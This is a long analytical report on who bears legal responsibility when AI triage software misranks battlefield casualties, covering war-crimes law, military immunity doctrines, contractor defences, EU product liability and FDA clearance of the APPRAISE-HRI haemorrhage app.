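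**Ignoring error reports** can turn an honest mistake into recklessness. Suppose reports show that a program wrongly delays care for people without sensors, and that each of them has a 2% chance of dying from the delay. If the program ranks 300 such people, the chance that at least one dies from the delay is 99.8%.

A commander who leaves the program running can therefore be almost certain that someone will die, without knowing who. It is unclear whether that knowledge satisfies Article 30 of the Rome Statute. Near-certainty alone can't be enough, since any method of triage will eventually cause a death through error. The stronger case against this commander is that he knew of a particular fault and could have had medics sort the affected patients by hand.

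**Understaffing oversight** is harder to punish because a commander may have nobody to spare. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility in military teams that include AI, warns of systems that nudge or coerce people into complying with an algorithm's assessment. It proposes borrowing methods from workplace safety to track how engaged people are in decisions. If a commander assigned one medic to check 40 rankings an hour while trained staff were free, the commander would have a weak defence and the medic a stronger one.

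### Why command responsibility does not fit a faulty device

Command responsibility is a specific legal doctrine, narrower than the everyday idea that commanders answer for whatever happens in their units. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction
2. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly
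3. the commander knew of the crimes or should have known
4. the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Command responsibility fits a case in which medics knowingly use a biased ranking as an excuse to neglect prisoners. A commander who should have known and did nothing can be guilty without sharing the medics' intent.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit a crime, and a medic who follows a faulty program's ranking without knowing about the fault has not committed one either. The doctrine therefore does not apply, however careless the commander was. It usually does not cover the conduct of the manufacturer's engineers either, because they are outside the commander's control.

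Commanders who were careless are therefore more likely to be charged with dereliction, while those who acted deliberately are more likely to be charged for their own acts. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a 2026 article, finds that commanders remain legally accountable for choosing targets but can't meaningfully exercise that responsibility when a system produces recommendations faster than people can review them. A triage system that reranked hundreds of casualties every minute would create the same problem.

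### Orders that a medic must refuse

American service members must refuse orders that would clearly violate the law of war, according to the Pentagon manual reproduced in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). But they don't have to examine every order for legal flaws, and may presume an order is lawful unless they know otherwise. The duty to refuse is also narrower for someone who isn't competent to judge whether an order violates the law of war.

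Any trained medic would recognise that an order to treat prisoners last, whatever their wounds, is illegal. But an order to follow a program's ranking looks lawful, and a medic may obey it until there is reason to think the ranking puts prisoners last. After that, following the order offers little protection. Under the American rules, acting on orders is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. A soldier with only basic first-aid training could rely on the defence for longer than a doctor.

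Refusing an order is also risky, because a military judge decides afterwards whether it was lawful. Willfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command is punishable by up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly by death in wartime. The British *Armed Forces Act 2006* requires people near the enemy to use their "utmost exertions" to carry out lawful commands.

A medic who overrides a triage program's ranking is not necessarily disobeying an order. Under American military law, the offence of disobedience requires a specific order to do or not do something, and regulations that only give guidance may not be enforceable as general orders. A force that wants medics to use their judgment should therefore describe the ranking as advice in its written instructions.

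Medics who refuse orders on grounds of conscience alone are poorly protected. During the Vietnam War, the American army doctor Howard Levy refused an order to train Special Forces medics in treating skin disease, saying that it conflicted with medical ethics. A court-martial sentenced him to three years' hard labour for the refusal and for public statements against the war. In *Levy v. Parker*, an appeal court ruled that the military offences covering his statements were too vague, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1974.

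The order Levy refused concerned training, and neither his case nor those of Billig and Keilloh involved an algorithm or a ranking of battlefield casualties. A medic ordered to treat a prisoner last would have a stronger argument for refusing than Levy did, because the order would break Article 12. The medic should give that reason when refusing, and record the prisoner's condition and the words of the order as soon as patient care allows.

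## Who must pay compensation when the advice was wrong?

A medic who has committed no offence may still have made a mistake for which somebody ought to pay compensation. Claims for compensation are civil cases, so the family of a dead casualty usually has to prove only that its account is more likely than not to be true. The family can seek it from a government or a company as well as from the medic.

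Suppose a triage program underestimates internal bleeding at an aid station abroad during a war, and four people die after waiting behind less urgent cases: a soldier of the force that uses the program, an allied soldier, a local civilian and an enemy prisoner. Article 12 forbids the medic to rank them by which side they are on, but compensation law treats their families very differently.

| Victim | Claim on the US government | Claim on the British government | Claim on the manufacturer |
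|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldier | No lawsuit, but service benefits | Possible for poor equipment or training | Possible |
| Allied soldier | No lawsuit | Uncertain | Possible |
| Local civilian | No lawsuit, and a doubtful administrative claim | Possible, with serious obstacles | Possible in law, hard in practice |
| Enemy prisoner | Almost none | Possible under human rights law | Possible in law, hardest in practice |

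A family suing for negligence must also prove that the wait "more likely than not" caused the death. If waiting cuts a casualty's chance of survival from 50% to 10% and he dies, the likelihood that prompt treatment would have saved him is 44%. That is just short of the negligence standard and far too low for a homicide conviction. Had his chance with prompt treatment been 80%, the likelihood would be 78% and the family could succeed. English courts award nothing for a lost chance of recovery that falls short of this standard, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), but courts in many American states do award compensation for one.

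### Why an American soldier's family cannot sue the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that soldiers cannot use it for injuries that arise from their service. Two of the three cases before the court concerned army surgeons. One man's body contained a 30-inch towel marked as the property of the Army's medical department, and the other man had died after allegedly unskilful treatment.

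The court reasoned that no private employer has an army's powers over people, and that a soldier's rights should not depend on where the Army posted him. Congress had also provided compensation that did not require a lawsuit. The dead man's widow stood to receive more than $22,000 in benefits, but could have won at most $15,000 in court.

This rule, the Feres doctrine, would bar a claim by the soldier's family whether they blamed the medic, the commander or the official who bought the software. It applies even if the careless person was a civilian employee of the government.

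The U.S. Code's *Exceptions* to the 1946 Act would also bar the other three families' claims. They exclude claims that arise in a foreign country, which alone is enough to bar claims from an aid station abroad. They also exclude claims that arise from combatant activities in time of war and claims about discretionary decisions, even when an official abused the discretion.

A family cannot sue the medic instead. Congress's *Public Law 94-464* (1976) made a claim against the United States the only remedy for malpractice by military medical staff. The current text, the U.S. Code's *Defense of certain suits arising out of medical malpractice*, covers paramedical and supporting personnel as well as doctors and nurses. A 1988 law protects federal employees in general, which should include an infantryman who followed an app's advice. The protection applies even when the claim against the government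 cannot succeed. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), a family alleged that an Army doctor in Italy had injured their child at birth. The foreign-country exception protected the government, and the Supreme Court held that the doctor was also immune.

In 2019 Congress let service members ask the Pentagon for malpractice compensation but, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) explains, did not let them sue. The U.S. Code limits these claims to care in certain military hospitals and clinics. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021) lists what this excludes, including care in the field, at battalion aid stations, on ships and planes, and in "deployed settings". The scheme therefore does not cover the soldier in the example.

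If the same program misjudged a soldier in a covered hospital at home, she could claim compensation, even for the loss of a chance of a better outcome. But the regulations exclude product-liability claims and treat the department's policy on patient triage as discretionary, so she would fail if she argued that the program was defective or that the hospital had chosen a bad triage rule. Her lawyer would have to argue that a doctor was careless to rely on the program.

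The family of the soldier who died at the aid station receives the ordinary benefits for a death in service, which is an advantage over a lawsuit that could take years. But because these benefits require no proof of fault, nobody has to find out whether the software was to blame.

### Allies, civilians and prisoners under American law

The **allied soldier** is not in the American uniformed services, so the 2019 scheme would not cover him wherever he was treated. NATO governments have also agreed to waive their own claims against one another when a soldier dies on duty. If an ally settles a third party's claim under such an agreement, the United States can repay its share, but the U.S. Code's *Property loss; personal injury or death* forbids repayment for acts of forces engaged in combat. In practice, the soldier's family will depend on his own country's pension.

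A civilian's best hope is the Foreign Claims Act, under which American military commissions can pay up to $100,000 for a death abroad. Claims must be made within two years. The death must be incident to noncombat activities, and the U.S. Code excludes claims that result "directly or indirectly" from American combat. The family of a truck driver who was hurt in a road accident and died after being misranked at the base hospital might qualify. If an American shell had wounded him, the Army could answer that his death resulted indirectly from combat. The family would say that the medical error, which delayed his treatment, was a separate cause. That seems fairer, but the Army has the stronger argument under the statute because of the word "indirectly".

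A **prisoner** who is a national of a country at war with the United States must meet one more condition to claim, which is that the commission or the local commander finds the prisoner "friendly". Few people captured while fighting will meet it. Since 2006, another statute has barred American courts from hearing suits against the government about its treatment of foreigners it has properly detained as enemy combatants.

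### Britain's narrower immunity

British soldiers have been able to sue their government since 1987, when Parliament suspended a ban dating from 1947. But the Ministry of Defence is still protected by combat immunity, a judge-made rule that soldiers owe one another no duty of care while fighting the enemy. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), the court applied this rule to reject a claim by a gunner who said his sergeant had carelessly fired a howitzer beside him in the Gulf War.

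*Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) concerned deaths in Iraq, where one British tank had fired on another and roadside bombs had killed soldiers in lightly armoured Land Rovers. The families of the tank crew that was hit said the ministry should have supplied better identification equipment and training before the battle. By four votes to three, the UK Supreme Court held that combat immunity did not automatically cover such failures and let the negligence claims go to trial. It did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent, and it warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on people in active operations. The dissenters feared that courts would end up judging how the country fights.

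Under *Smith*, combat immunity would probably cover a medic who accepts a wrong ranking from triage software under fire. It may not cover an official who issued the software from an office two years earlier without testing it or training anyone to doubt it. The ministry could argue that how much to spend on testing is a political choice, and *Smith* leaves room for that defence. Ministers can also revive the old ban on soldiers' claims for warlike operations abroad, so soldiers' right to claim is least secure in a large war.

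A claimant normally has three years to sue over an injury or death, and a judge may allow longer. For overseas operations, the Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021 stops judges from allowing more than six years. The time limit can start when the claimant learns of the injury and its cause, which matters if an audit exposes a faulty model long afterwards. Human rights claims must start within six years of the event or one year of the claimant learning of it, whichever is later.

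The prisoner is better off under British law than under American law. People in British custody abroad have rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, including a right to life that can require medical care. In *Alseran v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the High Court awarded damages to four Iraqis for their treatment in detention, although they had brought their claims under Iraqi law too late. The Convention may not cover a civilian whom British troops never detained. His family would probably have to sue under local law, within its time limit, and overcome combat immunity.

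### What a family must prove against the manufacturer

A manufacturer has no general immunity, so it is the obvious target for people who cannot sue the state. In the United States, most such claims fall under the law of the individual states, which varies. The usual requirements are:

| Claim | What the family must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unsafe | The program gave casualties without sensors a score of zero when it could have shown "not measured" |
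| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a risk, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have changed the outcome | The manual did not mention that nobody had tested the model on children |
| Negligence | The maker took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused the harm | Engineers released an update without repeating the safety tests |

Some states judge whether a design is defective by what an ordinary user would expect. A failure-to-warn claim can be lost on causation, because a medic with no other help might have used the program even if warned. Manufacturers can also usually meet the duty to warn by telling the medic or the army rather than the patient.

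American courts may not treat triage software as a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm that scored the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. A negligence claim avoids that problem because it concerns the company's conduct.

A breach of the Geneva Conventions does not create a claim against the company either. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that industry has no duty to make its products comply with the law of armed conflict, although the state may use only systems that do. The prisoner's family would have to show an ordinary product defect, and the evidence would be in the army's logs, which the government may withhold as secret.

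### The contractor defence and a model that keeps changing

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) arose from the death of a Marine helicopter pilot, who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court created a defence for manufacturers in that position, which it restated in the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). State law gives way if:

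1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The government contractor defence requires reasonably precise specifications, which are difficult to write for a learned model. In *Boyle*, the court contrasted the helicopter's escape hatch with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity, so the maker stays liable for how it is built. A contract that demands an AUROC of at least 0.85 resembles the air conditioner contract, because it leaves the manufacturer to choose the training data, the inputs and the treatment of missing readings. The defence also generally fails for stock models, so a company that sells the Army a commercial chatbot on rugged hardware may be unable to use it.

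Service members sued the earplug maker 3M over hearing loss. In 2020 a federal judge rejected 3M's contractor defence because the Army had not set reasonably precise specifications for the earplug's design. In 2023 the company agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the claims.

**Conformity** has to hold for the version that was running when the patient died. If the manufacturer retrained the model after the Army approved its weights, the approval was for a different product. A company could answer that the Army had approved continuous updating. That should protect it from a complaint that the model changed at all, but not from a complaint about a fault in an update that no official examined.

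To keep the defence, a manufacturer must also update its **warning** when it learns of new dangers, for example from field reports that its model misses bleeding in children. It has to disclose only the dangers it knows about, which gives it an incentive not to compare the model's errors across groups. A military buyer can remove that incentive by requiring the comparison in the contract.

| Version | What happened | Would the defence work? |
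|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The Army approves a fixed model, its thresholds and its rule for missing readings, knowing that it lacks data on civilians | Probably, for those features |
| 1.1 | The manufacturer retrains the model and installs it remotely | Probably not |
| 1.2 | The Army orders a new threshold despite the manufacturer's written objection | Probably, for the threshold |
| 1.3 | The Army approves an update, but the manufacturer withholds reports of missed bleeding | No |

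The manufacturer's safest course is therefore to freeze each version until the Army has reviewed it, but this could delay a correction that would save lives. An emergency procedure that lets a named official approve a described change within hours would reduce the conflict between legal protection and patient safety.

### What *Hencely* changes in a war zone

Until April 2026, some contractors had much broader protection from liability. The federal appeals court that covers Virginia and the Carolinas had held that nobody could sue a contractor under state law over combatant activities in which it worked under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

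In 2016, the soldier Winston Hencely confronted a suicide bomber at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The explosion killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled. The bomber worked on the base under the contractor Fluor, and the Army's investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the bomber. On 22 April 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Hencely's suit against Fluor could proceed, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The Court did not decide whether Fluor was negligent.

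To have a defence, a contractor in a war zone now has to point to a military decision it was carrying out. If its technician at a field hospital loads an unapproved threshold file, the company is in much the same position as Fluor. The company should still have a defence if a commander ordered the use of that file, because the choice was then the military's.

The ruling may also help foreigners. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington used the broad shield to reject claims against contractors by Iraqis held at Abu Ghraib prison. The new reasoning does not depend on the victim's nationality. A foreign family would still need a lawyer, evidence and a court willing to hear the case, possibly under the law of the country where the death occurred.

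Justice Alito, dissenting, expected contractors to defend themselves by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and questioning commanders. A triage company would have good reason to do this, for instance by arguing that the military was really at fault for leaving prisoners without sensors. The majority replied that a war zone might be a good case for Congress to act, but that courts could not bar all such suits themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their prices, so armies may indirectly pay part of the compensation.

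### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, settling a question that American courts have found difficult. It covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

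Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court must presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer that controls updates is also liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. The official explanation of the directive, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, distinguishes software from information. A digital treatment manual would be information, while a program that uses it to rank patients would be software.

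The directive has no military exclusion, and "any natural person" may claim compensation. But it applies only to products supplied for the Union market, or first used in the Union, in the course of a commercial activity.

- A French company that sells triage software to the French army appears to be covered, even if the patient later dies in Africa. A court would first have to decide which country's law governs the death.
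- A program that an army writes and uses itself is probably not covered, because running a field hospital is not a commercial activity.
- A program sold only to Ukraine's forces is outside the Union market.
- Free, open-source software that someone develops outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a paid product can be liable for the result.

Where the directive does apply, it is harsher on manufacturers than *Boyle*. Manufacturers escape liability if the defect comes from complying with legal requirements, but a buyer's specification does not clearly count as one. They cannot reduce what they owe the victim by blaming a medic who failed to override the program, and no contract can exclude the victim's claim. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that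 defence. That argument would be weak if the defect came from leaving civilians or children out of a model's training data, because their absence is easy to discover.

Secrecy could still defeat a claim. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, but the directive gives the claimant no similar right against an army that holds the patient's log and is not a party to the case.

### Claims between governments, and voluntary payments

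If the prisoner has no claim of his own, his government may have one. The Hague Convention of 1907 and Article 91 of Protocol I require a state that violates the law of war to pay compensation "if the case demands". The two governments normally settle such claims, and the family has no say in whether its government pursues one, drops it in a peace treaty or keeps the money.

States are occasionally ordered to pay compensation for failures in wartime medical care. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission found both states liable for failures in the medical care of prisoners of war, among many other violations. In 2009 it awarded each side more than $160 million, but neither is known to have paid. If a patient died because of an honest error, the family's government might not win even an award, since it would have to show a breach of the Geneva Conventions and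 not just a bad outcome.

Voluntary payments are quicker. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders commonly paid up to $2,500 for a civilian's death, without admitting fault. But Congress's 2019 law on such payments covers harm "incident to the use of force" and requires the recipient to be friendly to the United States. It would not cover a civilian who stepped on an enemy mine and then died at the back of an American triage queue, because no American force wounded him. The prisoner would also fail the friendliness requirement.

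## What do medical-device regulators check, and what follows from approval?

Medical-device regulators check whether a product is safe and works for its stated purpose, but not whether an army will use it impartially. In the United States, their approval can block many claims against the manufacturer by injured patients or their families.

### When advice becomes a medical device

In American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or other medical conditions. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must:

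1. not analyse a medical image, a signal from a sensor or laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements
2. display or analyse ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood-pressure result or a treatment guideline
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it
4. let that professional review the basis of its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

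The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual to make such changes without seeking public comment. According to the National Law Review, software no longer fails the third condition merely because it supports urgent decisions. Such software still fails the fourth, because the FDA reasons that someone facing a critical, urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The guidance is not binding, so a court could read the statute differently.

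A developer therefore can't avoid regulation by adding an override button and declaring that the medic decides. In an example close to battlefield evacuation, the FDA treats software as a device if it uses a radiologist's written findings to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major hospital, even though the software never analyses the scan.

The table applies the four conditions to three battlefield products. It is an interpretation, not a set of FDA rulings.

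| Condition | Risk score fed by a monitor | Language model for a soldier without a medic | Closed-loop pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Fails | Passes with typed text, fails with photographs | Fails |
| Ordinary medical information | Fails | Passes if its sources are well established | Fails |
| Supports a health professional | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| Time and means to review the advice | Fails | Fails for urgent questions | Fails |

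A score based on one pulse and one blood pressure that a medic typed in might meet the first condition, because the FDA does not generally count isolated vital signs as a pattern, but it would still fail the fourth in an emergency. The language model fails the third because its user, an infantryman with a first-aid course, is not a health professional under the FDA's definition, which requires a licence, registration or certificate from a state or other governing body. The same program might be exempt if a doctor used it to plan the next day's antibiotics.

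The rule distinguishes advice presented as an assessment of a particular patient from general advice in a printed handbook, which no device regulator has reviewed. This distinction can look arbitrary when a soldier may read the same advice in both.

When software counts as a medical device, the FDA demands more evidence the riskier it is. Moderate-risk products usually go through **clearance**, where the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The highest-risk products need **premarket approval**, where the manufacturer must show that the product itself is safe and effective. A third route, **De Novo**, is for new types of product with low or moderate risk.

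### What the Army had to show for APPRAISE-HRI

On 5 April 2024 the FDA cleared APPRAISE-HRI, an Android app that estimates the risk of haemorrhage. The U.S. Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* describes it as the first triage system the agency has cleared for this purpose. The app takes heart rate and blood pressure from one model of portable monitor and shows a medic a low, average or high risk level every minute.

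The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the clearance letter and the Army's summary of its evidence. The Army compared the app with an existing program that warns of unstable circulation. FDA rules for this type of product also required a usability assessment and clinical data independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients.

Developers trained the app on about 2,000 civilian casualties, according to HJF, a foundation that supported the project. They then tested it on earlier readings from 5,895 adult trauma patients, recorded in an emergency department or on the way to hospital. The table shows the first level the app gave each patient.

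| Risk level | Patients with haemorrhage | Other patients | Share with haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 1,347 | 1.8% |
| Average | 257 | 3,631 | 6.6% |
| High | 261 | 374 | 41.1% |

Bleeding patients were 6.88 times as likely as the others to be rated high (95% confidence interval 6.04 to 7.84). A high rating is therefore a useful signal, but the app rated 52% of the bleeding patients as average or low.

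The risk that each level indicates also depends on how common haemorrhage is. In the test, 9% of patients had one. If 30% of the casualties at an aid station did, and the app separated the groups equally well, about 7% of those rated low would have a haemorrhage, four times the share among patients rated low in the test. A medic who had learned the test figures would underestimate the risk for these casualties.

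The app performed consistently across age groups, sites and types of injury, with one exception. The evidence that a high level indicates bleeding was weaker for penetrating wounds, mainly because the test included few of them. The evidence behind the clearance is therefore weakest where a combat medic most needs it, for wounds caused by bullets and fragments.

Army medics in the usability study interpreted the display correctly and found it easy to use. The Army's summary does not report whether the app improved their decisions or whether they would notice a wrong level. In its letter, the FDA found the app substantially equivalent to its predecessor. That is a narrower conclusion than the one HJF attributes to the FDA, that the app was "a useful tool", a phrase that comes from the Army's summary.

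### Special routes for the armed forces

In 2017 Congress considered letting the Pentagon authorise unapproved medical products itself. Horowitz and Druckman (2017), in *New Legislation Increases Access to Medical Products for Military Applications*, explain that Congress passed a separate law instead. Under *Public Law 115-92* (U.S. Congress, 2017), the Defense Secretary can ask the FDA to speed up a product's development and review, which does not lower the standard of evidence.

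The law also widened **emergency use authorisation**, which lets people use an unapproved product for a limited purpose. *Public Law (PL) 115-92*, from the Army's medical research command (MRDC), explains that the threat no longer has to be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. It can be anything that poses an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to American forces. *Public Law 115-92* (Kelly, 2018) describes how the FDA used the new power in July 2018 to authorise French freeze-dried plasma.

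To grant such an authorisation, the FDA need only find that the product may be effective, that its likely benefits outweigh its risks and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The last condition could now hinder other bleeding scores, because their makers would have to explain why APPRAISE-HRI was inadequate. Kelly (2023) expects a lasting tension between how the FDA weighs risks for the public and how the Pentagon weighs them in war.

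A force can also use an uncleared device in a study, normally with the patient's consent. Pentagon rules prohibit research on detainees, except for investigational treatment when the detainee consents and the same product is available to Pentagon personnel.

Military purchasing can move faster than regulation. *Marine Corps fast-tracks AI-powered ultrasounds, blood coolers to battlefield* (Seck, 2026) reported in October that the US Marine Corps was accelerating its purchase of a portable smart ultrasound. This was a procurement decision, and it is unclear whether the FDA has cleared the device. Software that interprets the scans would need clearance or another legal route, because it analyses medical images.

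Two other military projects are easy to confuse with the Marines' purchase. The Defense Health Agency describes a field ultrasound that helps carers decide who needs help first. According to a contract notice reproduced by GovForum (2026), the contractor remains the FDA sponsor and is responsible for dealing with the FDA. Air Force Medicine's *Combat casualty care technology receives FDA breakthrough designation for the 'AI-GUIDE'* (2026) concerns a robotic ultrasound from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Breakthrough designation speeds up review but does not permit sale.

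### What the AI Act leaves out in Europe

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, which carry duties on data quality, logging and human oversight. But Article 2 excludes systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a triage program built only for an army is exempt from those duties.

The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", so the Act applies if a company also sells the program to civilian hospitals, or if an army lends it to an ambulance service after an earthquake. A military field hospital that treats local civilians is a harder case, because its work is both humanitarian and part of a military operation, and the Act does not specify which description prevails.

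The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has no general military exclusion, so triage software sold to an EU army would normally need certification. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A private certifier, called a notified body, must then examine the clinical evidence. National authorities can allow an uncertified device in the interest of patients' health, and hospitals may make devices for their own use under strict conditions. Device law therefore covers the software's safety and clinical performance, but the AI Act's more specific duties on data and human oversight do not apply.

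Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives. Under those rules, much advisory software has fallen into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers largely certify their own products. The same triage program could therefore face a lighter check in Britain than in France. The Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI adds requirements for human control and training, but the ministry itself enforces them.

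American, EU and British regulators assess a product for use on the patients its maker specifies. The US Army asked for clearance to use the app to screen "U.S. Service members", so the FDA did not need to ask how it would rank a prisoner. A device can therefore meet every regulator's requirements and still rank patients in the biased way that Article 12 forbids.

### What approval does to a lawsuit

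A 1976 American statute prevents states from setting safety requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones. Whether the statute blocks a patient's claim depends mainly on how the device reached the market.

| FDA status | Effect on claims under state law |
|---|---|
| Exempt from device rules | The 1976 statute gives no protection |
| Cleared | Most claims survive |
| Premarket approval | Most claims about design and warnings fail |
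| Emergency authorisation | A separate federal declaration can block nearly all claims |

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a cleared pacemaker because the FDA had reviewed its equivalence to older devices rather than its safety. The court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a clearance application and 1,200 hours reviewing one for premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked claims over a balloon catheter that had premarket approval and had burst in a patient's artery. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

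In *Riegel*, the court reasoned that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped. This is a fair argument for deferring to a regulator that has weighed both. It is less convincing if the regulator saw evidence only on soldiers and the injured patient is a child, but the statute would probably still block much of the claim by the child's family.

The FDA has cleared APPRAISE-HRI but not approved it, so a company that sold it under licence from the Army could face design-defect claims. The company might argue that the FDA's special requirements for this type of product block those claims. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about tampon warnings in 1997. This defence is separate from the contractor defence, which depends on what the military specified. In Europe, certification does not prevent a patient from claiming compensation.

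### Why families can rarely sue the regulator

If the FDA cleared a program after overlooking a serious flaw, the bar on claims about discretionary government decisions would usually protect the agency. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that bar to aviation officials who had certified an aircraft after only spot checks. A regulator has less protection if it breaks a mandatory rule than if it merely uses poor judgment. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because officials had allegedly licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required.

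Even a *Berkovitz* claim would fail if the patient died at an aid station abroad. The foreign-country exception applies even when officials made the careless decision in Washington, as the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). A soldier's family would also face the *Feres* doctrine.

The best argument for protecting regulators from lawsuits is that they would otherwise be too cautious. People harmed by an approved product can identify themselves, but nobody can tell which casualties died because a useful product was still under review. Europe's private certifiers have less protection. In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants, the EU's highest court left their liability to national law, and French appeal courts later found the certifier TÜV Rheinland negligent.

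### Updates, failures and patients outside the label

The FDA's letter on APPRAISE-HRI requires the Army to review and document every design change. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new clearance. Retraining the model on combat casualties would probably need one. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to make changes without a new application if the FDA has already agreed to a plan for them. For triage software, the plan should set tests that each update must pass for every group of patients.

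Software updates are harder to distribute to devices that stay offline. The Pentagon's field ultrasound must accept updates without connecting to any network, so different devices could run different versions for months. Incident reports therefore need to record which version the device was running.

American manufacturers must normally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. EU rules generally allow 15 days for serious incidents and 10 for deaths. But a manufacturer can report only what the army tells it, and triage failures are easy to miss. If an app rates a casualty as low risk and he bleeds to death, his death looks like any other combat death.

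The Army both holds the clearance for APPRAISE-HRI and treats the patients, so it has the records but also an interest in a good result. It should count every casualty the app scored, because five low ratings among 100 bleeding casualties would match the test results, but five among 20 would suggest a fault.

**Off-label use** means using a product for patients or purposes it is not authorised for. American law generally lets doctors do this with a device that is legally on sale, although the manufacturer may not promote such use. A medic is therefore not negligent merely because they use APPRAISE-HRI on a prisoner. Using it on a five-year-old would be much harder to defend, because the test included nobody under 18.

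The label is a poor guide to which patients the app works for. It does not cover an adult civilian hurt in a road accident, who resembles many of the patients in the test, but it does cover an American soldier with a gunshot wound, an injury on which there is little evidence. If the Army followed the label strictly, only its own soldiers would get a score. It could instead ask the FDA to extend the clearance to all adults, and collect more data on penetrating wounds before relying on the app for anyone who has them.

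## How should blame be divided among all those involved?

Nobody appears to have publicly blamed a death on battlefield triage software, but this is only weak evidence that the software is harmless. The American College of Surgeons reported that Ukraine's forces already use AI triage modules, and deaths after a wrong ranking are easy to miss. The OECD's *Ukrainian Military Deploys Vepr AI-Powered Robotic Medevac* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions no harm from a robot that can evacuate two wounded soldiers by itself. But the entry announces the robot's approval for combat, so there had been little time for any harm to become known.

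### A death in Brazil

The closest known case is a civilian one from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, which in May 2026 began using Core-MG, a system that ranks patients waiting for hospital beds. According to Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, Rebeca Molina, 32, entered hospital on 2 June with suspected gallstones and quickly got worse. Her family says the system scored her at 6.8 when she should have been a 10, and that she therefore waited five days for a transfer to intensive care, 300 km away. She died hours after arriving. Doctors listed septic shock as the cause but were still investigating other conditions, so nobody has established that a higher score would have saved her.

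Molina's family and the state disagree about whether doctors or the system made the decisions. His twin sister, a lawyer, said that doctors had lost the autonomy to judge who was gravely ill. The state's news agency, Agência Minas, reports in *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* that the system makes a first classification and doctors then reassess every request. If so, a doctor approved Molina's wait. But requests rose from about 2,500 to 4,500 a day in the first month, so unless the state added doctors, they had little more than half as much time for each request as before.

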